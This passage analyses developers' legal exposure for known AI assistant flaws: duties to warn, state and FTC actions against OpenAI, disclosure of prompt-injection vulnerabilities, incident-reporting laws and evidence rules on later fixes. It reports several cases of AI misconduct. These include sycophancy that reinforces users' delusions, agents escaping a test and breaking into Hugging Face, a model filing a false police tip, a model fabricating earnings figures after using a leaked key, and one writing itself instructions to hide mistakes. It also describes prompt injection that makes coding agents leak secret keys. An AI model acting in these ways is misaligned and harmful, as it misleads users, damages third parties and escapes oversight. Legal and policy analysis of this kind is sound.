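These conditions often protect the makers of physical goods. A company that sold a lathe in 1985 may not know who owns it now. The provider of an online assistant, however, has an account for most of its users and can show every user a message within hours. It also knows which model each person used, so it can warn only those the flaw affected.

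The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what such a warning could add. OpenAI explained the problem on its website, and restoring the previous version protected people from further flattery. But a user who had spent the weekend hearing from ChatGPT that his family was plotting against him could not tell from the change that the model had been unusually ready to agree. OpenAI could have told him in a short message inside ChatGPT, at almost no cost. It could object that most users had come to no harm, and that the message might have alarmed people who had received sound advice.

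Not every state has adopted section 10, and it fits a service awkwardly because a service has no single moment of sale. The lack of a single sale may help claimants. If a company supplies the assistant again in each conversation, the ordinary duty to warn applies each time, and the claimant does not need a special rule about later warnings. A developer that learned of a flaw in March would then struggle to excuse its failure to warn a user in June by arguing that nobody knew about the flaw in January.

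### How a warning can count against the company

A warning about a behaviour also proves that the company knew of it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests with "undesirable content such as giving advice on committing crimes". The Florida Attorney General now quotes that sentence as evidence that OpenAI had known for years that its product advised people on committing dangerous acts.

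Florida reads more into the sentence than it contains. Saying that a model *may* give such advice is not an admission that it was giving it to the public, and the sentence doesn't mention flattery or delusions. Still, the example explains why a company's lawyers might prefer a vague warning that the assistant can make mistakes. The company admits almost nothing by giving that warning, whereas publishing a system card with a failure rate for each type of conversation gives claimants precise figures.

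Staying silent is rarely safer, though. Claimants can usually obtain internal test results during a lawsuit, so a company that kept quiet would face the same proof that it knew about the behaviour, without having warned anyone. A jury might also treat the silence as concealment, which can support punitive damages.

### Silence, half-truths and false assurances

Deception law covers what a company claimed about its product as well as what it failed to disclose. Federal law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the states have similar statutes. Florida's courts define a deceptive act as a "representation, omission, or practice" that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A state attorney general enforcing such a law generally does not have to prove that a false claim caused a particular death. Because the claim itself is the wrong, a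 company can be liable for exaggerating the safety of a product that is not legally defective.

Pure silence is the hardest kind of nondisclosure to treat as deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive practices, considered it in *International Harvester* (1984). The company had sold tractors whose hot fuel could shoot out of the tank and catch fire when someone opened the cap. It told farmers in its manuals not to open the cap on a hot or running tractor, but did not explain what could happen. The FTC held that this silence was not deceptive, because the company had not said anything misleading, but that it was unfair, because it caused substantial injury that farmers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

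Florida alleges that OpenAI never warned that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. Because the alleged wrong is an omission, the state's unfairness claim seems a better fit than its deception claim, although Florida's definition of deception does include omissions. Warnings also matter to unfairness, because people can more easily avoid a harm they know about. OpenAI will point to its disclaimers, and Florida can answer that a flattered or frightened user cannot make much use of them.

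A half-truth is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it omits. Florida cites advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business, without mentioning that it can be wrong. The farm may well have benefited from ChatGPT, but whether the advertisement misleads depends on what viewers take from it, and by 2026 many of them had seen a chatbot make a mistake. Florida has a stronger argument about health, where a wrong answer is more dangerous and harder for an ordinary person to spot. The warning under the chat box may not repair a misleading advertisement, because the FTC has long held that accurate small print does not necessarily cure a false headline.

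A false assurance is the clearest wrong. Florida's main example is OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". OpenAI can defend the wording, since "helps" is weaker than a promise of safety and the safeguards for teenagers do exist. Its statement that safety is core to its mission is probably too vague to prove false. Claims about what a company did are easier to test. Florida alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how thoroughly it tested its models, and that it replaced months of safety testing for GPT-4o with one week. Documents can show how long the tests took and what the company told the public about them.

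Florida goes further and treats the way the assistant talks as a false claim, because ChatGPT uses "I" and expresses emotions it does not have. If a court accepted that the assistant's words were OpenAI's representations, the reassurances to Brooks would be false assurances, and sycophancy could become a form of deceptive trade practice. That would be a large step. Most users know they are talking to a machine, and OpenAI would argue that the assistant's replies are not advertising.

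### The state lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman personally. The state alleges deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community). It seeks an injunction, damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

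The way a court counts violations could matter more than the limit of $10,000 per violation. Suppose, hypothetically, that a million Floridians each saw at least one of 20 misleading advertisements. The maximum penalty would be $200,000 if each advertisement counts as one violation, but $10 billion if each person who saw one counts separately.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Each sued in its own state courts, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). On that theory, sycophancy is both the harmful behaviour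 and the reason people believed the claims of safety. Levy reports that Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, a version it introduced in August with stronger safeguards. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it.

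Average daily use is a weak answer to claims about a vulnerable minority. If 99 teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one used it for five hours, the average would still be under 13 minutes. The break reminders are based on time spent, so they may reach that one user, but they don't explain the danger. The new teen version is better evidence of care, though it cannot show that OpenAI's earlier claims were true when the company made them.

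Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). California's case concerns the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

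The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The assurance may be easier to prove false than any claim about teenagers' safety, because the company's own monitoring records should show how much oversight there was. No reported ruling in any of the state cases has decided whether OpenAI deceived anyone.

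### The federal inquiries

The FTC is considering the same kind of claim but has not accused any company. Its inquiry began in the summer, and on 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was looking into possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026)).

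An unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The source also said that the agency planned to compel senior executives to testify. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and that Anthropic had said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

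The FTC's request for marketing materials alongside incident records suggests it wants to compare what the companies told the public with what they knew. A specific, prominent warning would help a company in that comparison, even if it also proved the company knew of the risk, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a risk it described to its users.

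## Must known behaviours be reported to authorities or published?

A company that knows of a flaw may have to tell a public authority, other companies or the general public, as well as its own users. The software industry has an established process for disclosing code defects, but it does not cover most behavioural flaws, and the newer laws on AI incidents generally apply only after an attack or serious harm. A company can therefore know for months that its assistant reinforces users' false beliefs without having to report this to anyone.

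### How software vulnerabilities become public

Suppose a researcher discovers that a file-sharing program lets strangers read private folders. She reports this privately to the maker, perhaps through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such reports. By custom, she gives the maker about 90 days to prepare a fix before she publishes anything. The maker, or another authorised organisation, assigns the flaw a CVE number so that everyone can identify it. Once the fix is ready, the maker publishes an advisory that lists the affected versions, the flaw's severity and the version that fixes it. Companies run scanners that compare their installed software with these records and flag every machine still running a vulnerable version.

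Sycophancy does not fit the CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability, which is a weakness that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. Sycophancy damages a person's judgement, usually without any attacker.

Prompt injection fits the definition of a vulnerability, because an attacker can use it to steal data, but there is often no safe version to recommend. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites a January 2026 analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable. Attacks adapted to the agents' defences succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. If a single CVE covered that general weakness, scanners would flag every version of every agent, and no update would clear the alert. Scanners also cannot check an assistant that runs on the developer's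 servers, because the customer has no installed copy.

Companies and researchers may also disagree about whether there is a flaw to report. A developer may regard an assistant's occasional obedience to planted instructions as a known limit of the technology that customers should plan for, while a researcher who has just extracted a password that way regards it as a security hole.

### Three coding agents and no advisory

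According to The Next Web, the security researcher Aonan Guan reported prompt injection flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary. Programmers connect these agents to their GitHub projects to review code or respond to problem reports. Guan showed that an outsider could make each agent reveal secret keys, including some that give access to the project.

Anthropic received its report in October 2025. In November it raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid Guan $100. It also updated the "security considerations" section of its documentation. GitHub paid $500 in March 2026, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory.

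This matters most to people using old versions. Programmers often keep a project on one version of a tool so that an unexpected update cannot break it. They then rely on scanners and advisories to learn when that version becomes unsafe. Guan complains that these users may never find out, because scanners have no CVE to match and security teams have no advisory to follow up.

The Next Web reports only GitHub's reasons. GitHub first dismissed the finding as a "known issue" that it "could not reproduce". Both can be true of a behavioural flaw, which may not appear on every run, but neither is a good reason for silence after GitHub had paid for the report. Anthropic's change to its documentation suggests that the company saw the problem partly as a risk for users to manage. That view is hard to reconcile with a rating of 9.4, and people who installed the tool months earlier have little reason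 to reread its documentation.

The Next Web reports that there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents, and that the available remedies are only partial. This explains why a company might hesitate to call a version "fixed", but it could still have published an advisory saying that older versions were more exposed, that the newer one reduced the risk, and that users should limit which keys the agent can reach.

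### Prompt injections that did get CVEs

In June 2025 Microsoft published a vulnerability record, CVE-2025-32711, for a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant. The security company Aim Security had found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could obtain a user's internal data by sending an email with instructions planted in it, without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and scanners had nothing to flag. The record still told customers what had gone wrong and how serious it was.

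In August 2025 Microsoft issued another CVE, for a prompt injection flaw affecting GitHub Copilot and the programming tool Visual Studio. This time users could install an updated version, so the process worked almost normally.

Each of the two entries describes a specific way planted text could do damage in a particular product. Microsoft could fix both problems without removing the model's tendency to obey such text. The Next Web mentions three CVEs in an Anthropic tool that connects assistants to code repositories. These similarly concerned ordinary programming errors that an attacker could reach through a planted instruction. Companies seem more willing to issue a CVE when they can point to a component they have changed. Guan's reports concerned tools with identifiable versions, so they were closer to these examples than to sycophancy.

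### Four reporting laws

Several recent laws require companies to report certain events to a public authority, whether or not the underlying flaw has a CVE. In Europe, these are the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, and the AI Act. In the United States, they are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover developers of the most powerful models.

| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty |
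|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | A national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
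| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, the police or another suitable authority | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

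The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report some security problems since 11 September 2026, although the fines start only in December 2027. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product once it has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, and must also report a severe incident affecting the product's security. The Act covers software supplied in the EU and any remote processing the software needs, so it probably covers an assistant's phone app and the model behind it. It may not cover an assistant that people use only through a website.

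The duty to report would apply if a real attacker used a planted instruction to cause a leak. The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and "susceptibility" fits prompt injection well. Guan's findings would not have triggered the duty, because the Act's preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. Sycophancy would not trigger it either. Actions that an agent takes without being asked are harder to classify. If an agent deleted a customer's records, the customer could argue that the product had failed to protect important data, but the drafters were mainly concerned with security breaches.

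The manufacturer must also inform affected users about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident. From 11 December 2027, the Act will generally require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, including the affected products and the severity. They may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the fix. A company that repaired a coding agent it sold in the EU without disclosing the problem would then find that much harder to justify, unless it argued that a partial remedy was not a fix.

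**The AI Act.** Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones, must report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
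- serious harm to property or the environment

The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice agree to reporting deadlines, such as 10 days for a death and five for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model.

This is the only one of the four laws that could plausibly cover sycophancy. If a user in France died by suicide after an assistant had encouraged his plans for weeks, the words "directly or indirectly" seem broad enough to include the death. The company would first have to know about the death and suspect that its model had contributed. Flattery that left a user deluded but physically safe would probably not count unless it seriously harmed his health. A leak caused by planted instructions could count if it exposed personal data in breach of people's rights, and an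 action that an agent took without being asked could count if it seriously damaged property.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose assistant will often fall outside that category. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules until December 2027 or later.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.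 The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A suicide following months of flattery from an assistant would probably not qualify. The law does not define "loss of control", but a sycophantic model answering its user normally has not escaped anyone's control in the ordinary sense. A leak of business files caused by planted instructions would not qualify either. An action nobody asked for would qualify only if it injured someone or involved the kind of deception the law describes. Even the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents might not have met the test, since no one reported a death or injury. The European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit that event better.

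Governor Kathy Hochul signed **New York's RAISE Act** in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It uses nearly the same four categories as SB 53, so the answers for the three behavioural flaws are the same. The main differences are a shorter reporting deadline and a dedicated office to receive the reports.

Neither state law gives an injured person a right to sue over a missed report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a claimant may not learn that a report exists until the parties exchange evidence.

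Other laws fill some of the gaps. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an organisation must normally notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours, whether a bug or a planted instruction caused it. That duty often falls on the deployer. From July 2027, California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will indicate how often operators detected users in crisis, but they won't measure how often a chatbot made a crisis worse.

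### The false tip in Philadelphia

The tip that Anthropic's model submitted through a Philadelphia police website is a useful test of these rules because the behaviour was plainly wrong and affected a public body, yet caused little measurable harm. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case", as ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports. The website's system marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it.

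None of the four laws appears to have required a report. No malicious actor exploited a vulnerability, so the main condition for reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act was not met. Nobody suffered the kind of harm that the AI Act lists. SB 53 requires a report only when there is death, injury, a catastrophe or deception of the developer, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it may not be a frontier model under that law. The RAISE Act was not yet in force.

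The answer could have been different if the tip had described a real man and officers had injured him during an arrest. Anthropic would then have had to consider whether it had lost control of a frontier model and so caused an injury. The model's conduct would have been the same, but the failure of a spam filter that Anthropic had no influence over would have made it reportable.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published its report two days later. That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. But Mitchell (2026), citing TechCrunch, writes in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic discovered the incident only after more than two months. If so, most of the delay occurred before Anthropic noticed the incident, and it told the police less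 than three weeks after discovering it.

A stricter reporting deadline would therefore have made little difference, because these deadlines generally start when the company learns of an incident. A duty to monitor agents while they act on real websites, or to keep them from submitting forms during tests, would have helped more. Strict deadlines without such a duty could give a company a reason not to look closely for incidents.

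### Voluntary reports

Anthropic published its findings as part of an effort to report on its models' behaviour more often. It informed each government agency involved and briefed the White House. OpenAI went further and set itself deadlines, but only after outsiders exposed an incident it had kept to itself.

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about it for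 weeks, and adds that the episode did not fit neatly into the European code's categories of security breaches and serious harm.

OpenAI published its rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means that a model's behaviour departs from human values or safety goals. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain the process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. They then put it on one of three tracks:

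- Cases that are ready for disclosure become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12 business days.
- Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving other organisations, take longer.

OpenAI employees who think the company is wrongly withholding a case can take it to senior leaders. The company may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but it may delay the details for legal or security reasons.

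The framework's main advantage over the four laws is that nobody has to be hurt before OpenAI reports a behaviour. The first six reports described a model that used a leaked key it had found online and then invented earnings figures when it could not retrieve the real ones, and another that wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes. No law discussed above would clearly have required OpenAI to disclose either case. If OpenAI's model had sent the Philadelphia tip, the framework would probably have covered it, though perhaps on the slowest track because the tip involved the police.

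The deadlines may be less strict than they sound. OpenAI said the six reports covered behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed some of the behaviour long after it happened, a delay that the six- and 12-day limits do not shorten.

Constantin (2026) points out in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that all six cases also came from unreleased models or training runs. The reports are valuable to researchers, but the public learns little from them about the assistants it already uses. Sycophancy towards an ordinary user could count as misalignment in OpenAI's sense, though none of the first six reports concerned it. A leak caused by planted instructions may not count, because an outsider plants them. OpenAI's separate public bug bounty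 accepts reports of prompt injection and other harms outside the usual definitions of security, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches a public Safety Bug Bounty programme*. But Guan found that a company can pay for a report without publishing it.

No regulator can fine OpenAI just for missing its own six-day deadline. The promise may still have some legal force, because a company that advertises prompt disclosure and then hides incidents risks a claim that it deceived consumers. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the company hoped its framework would inform shared standards and regulations. A shared standard would help because each developer now decides which of its own failures are worth reporting.

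### When publication helps attackers

The usual argument for secrecy is that attackers read advisories too. This justifies a short delay for a code defect, because the maker can publish once the fix is ready. But prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so a company that waits for one could keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that reporting such attacks privately makes little sense. Blocking one malicious prompt protects hardly anyone, because researchers often find another the same day, and calling the flaw "fixed" gives customers false confidence. The essay recommends sharing malicious prompts openly and quickly, as security companies do with malware, and reserving formal disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, including what it can read and do.

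The comparison with malware is only partly convincing. Security companies usually share a malicious file's hash, a short code that identifies the file but cannot be used to rebuild it, whereas a malicious prompt is readable text that anyone can copy. Sharing the prompt also protects defenders less, because an attacker can reword it in seconds. The essay's point about architecture is stronger, because a customer who learns that an agent reads strangers' messages while holding the project's passwords can understand the risk and take the passwords away without seeing a working attack.

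Publication puts some users at greater risk, particularly those who never update. Suppose 4,000 projects use an old version of a coding agent, a newer version blocks the attack, and an advisory would persuade 3,000 of them to switch. Publication makes attacks on the other 1,000 more likely. If we ignore the period while people are updating, it still reduces the total number of attacks unless the rate against those 1,000 at least quadruples. If only 400 projects would update, publication would do more harm than good once the rate against the rest rose by more than about 11 per cent. A company therefore has a better case for contacting customers privately first if few of them are likely to respond to an advisory.

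Anthropic's October report described types of unintended actions, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, but did not name the organisations involved. Anthropic explained that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems, and that they had asked not to be named. Without the names, outsiders cannot easily check the company's judgement that the impact was "minimal". A confidential report to a regulator could solve that problem, but none of the four laws clearly requires one for incidents this small.

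The security argument for keeping test results on sycophancy secret is very weak. Publishing how often a model validates delusions in test conversations gives an attacker almost nothing useful, while doctors, parents and deployers could use the figure immediately.

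## What does a later fix do to a claim?

Suppose a company's assistant is too quick to praise people who say they feel well and want to stop taking prescribed medicine. In January the company finds in tests that the assistant approves of the plan in 40 of every 100 such conversations. In February the assistant encourages A, who has epilepsy, to stop taking her tablets, and she has a seizure and falls down a staircase. In March the company releases a retrained version that approves in only 8 of every 100. In April the old version, which B's health app still runs, gives B the same encouragement, with the same result. In May the same thing happens to C, who is using the new version.

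The example is invented, but most fixes to a behavioural flaw will leave people in these three positions, because the fix comes after some injuries and seldom prevents all later ones.

### A: injured before the fix

A keeps her claim after the fix. The court will ask whether the assistant was defective, or the company careless, in February, and nothing the company did in March changes the answer. For example, families have continued to sue over GPT-4o since OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), dated four months later, alleges that the model's design caused Alice Carrier's suicide.

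A's best evidence dates from January, when the company measured the problem and decided how to respond. She still has to show that a reasonable company would have acted before her seizure. Retraining a model and checking the result may take weeks, but a company can change a system prompt in minutes. OpenAI did so in April 2025, on the day it recognised that GPT-4o had become too flattering.

A would also like to tell the jury about the March fix, which cut the failure rate by four-fifths, because jurors may wonder why the company hadn't made it in January. American courts often don't allow that argument.

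### What Rule 407 excludes

A subsequent remedial measure is a change, made after an injury, that would have made the injury less likely. In federal courts, *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars claimants from using such a change to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. Most states have a similar rule.

The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a repair is weak evidence of fault, because people also improve things that were already acceptable. It cited an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that people must have been foolish in the past because they have since learned more. The committee gave more weight to a second reason, that companies might put off a repair if jurors could treat it as a confession.

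The rule allows evidence of a later change for other purposes. A claimant may use it to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that. In *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), a case about a plane crash, the court admitted evidence that Boeing had later redesigned the part blamed for the accident. A defendant can usually prevent this use of the evidence by conceding that it could have made the change earlier.

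That concession may be awkward for a developer whose main argument is that nobody can eliminate the flaw. But a developer can accept that a fix was feasible and still argue that it was not worth making. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), a snow thrower manufacturer accepted that it could have fitted extra safety devices but argued that they were not worth the expense and inconvenience. The Ninth Circuit held that the jury should not have heard about the manufacturer's later changes. Similarly, the company in the example could argue that a more cautious model refuses too many sensible questions about medicine, and still keep the March fix out of evidence.

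A claimant may also use a later change to challenge a witness's credibility, which is called impeachment. If an engineer testifies that the February model was the safest anyone could have built, A's lawyer can ask about the March version. Judges tend to keep this exception narrow because a later repair could be used to challenge almost any denial of fault. They can also exclude evidence that fits an exception if its likely unfairness substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

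Rule 407 prevents A from proving a defect by comparing the February model with the March one in the replay test, although that is the obvious comparison and would give an excess share of 80 per cent. The rule does not list causation among its forbidden purposes, so she can argue that the comparison shows only what caused her injury, but a judge may decide that it is still being used to prove a defect. Her experts would be safer comparing the February model with a competitor's, or with a version the company had already tested before February.

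A claimant who sues only the deployer can use a developer's later fix as evidence more freely, because courts generally apply Rule 407 only to a defendant's own measures. In *Pau v. Yosemite Park and Curry Co.* (1991), a woman died on a rented bicycle, and the National Park Service later put up a sign about cycling on the path. The Ninth Circuit held that Rule 407 did not bar evidence of the sign in a case against the rental company. By the same reasoning, a developer's retraining could be evidence against a deployer that had no part in it.

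### California and Texas

California's rule on later repairs, as quoted in Advocate Magazine's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence*, mentions only negligence and "culpable conduct". The state's Supreme Court decided how that wording applies to product liability in *Ault v. International Harvester*. Darrell Ault was a passenger in a Scout, an off-road vehicle, when it fell 500 feet into a canyon in 1964. He blamed metal fatigue in the gear box, which was made of an aluminium alloy. The manufacturer said the gear box had broken on impact, and blamed the driver or the road. Three years after the accident, it began making the part from malleable iron. The jury heard about the change and awarded Ault $700,000.

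In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the court upheld the verdict. The rule excluding evidence of later repairs did not apply, because strict liability does not depend on culpable conduct. Justice Mosk, writing for the majority, also doubted that the rule would encourage mass producers to make repairs. He reasoned that a company that makes tens of thousands of units will improve a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it alone would bring more lawsuits and bad publicity.

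Justice Clark dissented, arguing that car makers make hundreds of changes in each year's model, mostly for reasons of cost, efficiency or sales, and that a jury that hears about only one of them may take it for a confession. *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases*, from an evidence treatise, adds that small manufacturers may be more easily deterred than the large one in *Ault*, and that damages cost a company the same whether the claim is for negligence or strict liability. Many states follow *Ault*, but federal courts mostly rejected it, and since 1997 Rule 407 has expressly covered product defects.

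Both opinions in *Ault* apply well to AI assistants. A developer with millions of users has strong reasons to repair a dangerous flaw regardless of the rules of evidence. But Clark's point about new models is even more persuasive for assistants than for cars, since retraining can alter billions of weights at once. A claimant would need to show that the new version treats the relevant kind of conversation differently, and that the difference makes it safer.

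Under *Ault*, the dispute over product status also affects whether a claimant can use a later fix as evidence. If a California court decides that an assistant is a service, the claimant cannot sue in strict liability, and the exclusion for negligence claims applies in full.

Whether a plaintiff can use a later fix as evidence can depend as much on the court as on the claim. The two estates suing over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother rely on many of the same conversations, but the mother's estate is suing in a California state court and Soelberg's in a federal court. If OpenAI changed its safeguards after the deaths, the mother's estate could use the changes to prove a design defect, while Soelberg's estate generally could not.

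Texas, like the federal courts, generally excludes evidence of later repairs. But under the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*, if a manufacturer notifies a purchaser in writing of a defect in its product, that notice is admissible to prove the defect. If the company in the example emails its subscribers in March to say that the old version gave dangerous advice about medicine, A can show that email to a Texas jury.

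The exception suits a car maker's recall letter better than a message about an assistant. A paying subscriber may count as a purchaser, but someone using the free version probably does not. A post on the company's website is not addressed specifically to purchasers. The company will also argue that it was describing a behaviour, not admitting a defect. The exception gives the company's lawyers another reason to prefer vague wording, though a vague notice protects B less.

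| May the jury hear about the March fix? | Federal court | California state court | Texas state court |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, to prove a defect in strict liability | No | Yes | No, but it may see a written notice of the defect to a purchaser |
| A, to prove negligence | No | No | No |
| B or C, to prove either | Yes, because the fix came before the injury | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |

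The table leaves out the exceptions for feasibility and impeachment.

### Which changes count as measures?

The committee's notes to Rule 407 list repairs, safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees as examples of remedial measures. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous tendency is clearly a repair. A changed system prompt resembles a new company rule, since it sets rules for the assistant's behaviour. An added filter or age check resembles a safety device.

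An internal post-mortem differs from a fix because finding out what went wrong does not by itself make anyone safer. McQuillan's *Limiting Limited Liability* cites *In re Aircrash in Bali* (1989), where the Ninth Circuit held that a report dated a day after a plane crash was not a remedial measure. *§407 Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a guide to Missouri law, describes a similar ruling on a railway's investigation reports. If the company in the example wrote a report in March on how the flaw arose, A could probably use the account of the causes, though a judge might remove the list of planned repairs. But the company may be able to keep the report confidential if its lawyers commissioned it to prepare for a lawsuit.

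Courts disagree most about changes that had nothing to do with the claimant's injury. Denise Chlopek permanently damaged her toe by using a cooling device continuously after surgery. The manufacturer later changed the label to warn against using the device for more than 12 hours a day. Chlopek said that the change was not a response to her injury or to safety concerns, but the Seventh Circuit excluded evidence of it, holding that the manufacturer's motive was irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), a case about a hernia implant, a federal judge in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later change. He reasoned that the rule would otherwise exclude evidence of even a change made ten years later. McQuillan favours that approach.

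This disagreement matters for assistants because developers regularly replace their models for commercial reasons. Under *Chlopek*, a new model counts as a remedial measure if it would have made A's injury less likely, even if the company released it because it writes better code. Under *Davol*, a routine release is outside the rule, so A could offer it as evidence, but a release unrelated to safety is weak evidence of whether the earlier model was defective. *Who Knew?*, by Boyko and Vacca, considers companies that make improvements without knowing that the claimant has been hurt. The case for excluding evidence of those improvements is weaker, because a company can hardly be responding to an injury it hasn't heard of, though it may still worry about claimants it doesn't yet know.

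The timing of a change can be just as hard to determine. Rule 407 does not cover a measure the company took before the injury, even if the product had already been released. Minnesota's courts take the same view, according to a comment on the state's rule published by its legislature. Missouri goes further and does not protect a measure the defendant had planned before the accident. If the company started retraining in January, A could use the March release as evidence in Missouri. In federal court, she could probably use only the January plan.

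These rules assume that an injury happens on a particular day, as in a crash. But an assistant may strengthen a user's delusion from January to May, and the company may fix the assistant in March, after some of the harm and before the rest. The user will argue that the injury was the final crisis, which came after the fix, so the jury can hear about the fix. The company will point to the user's decline before March to argue that the injury came first and the jury should not hear about the fix.

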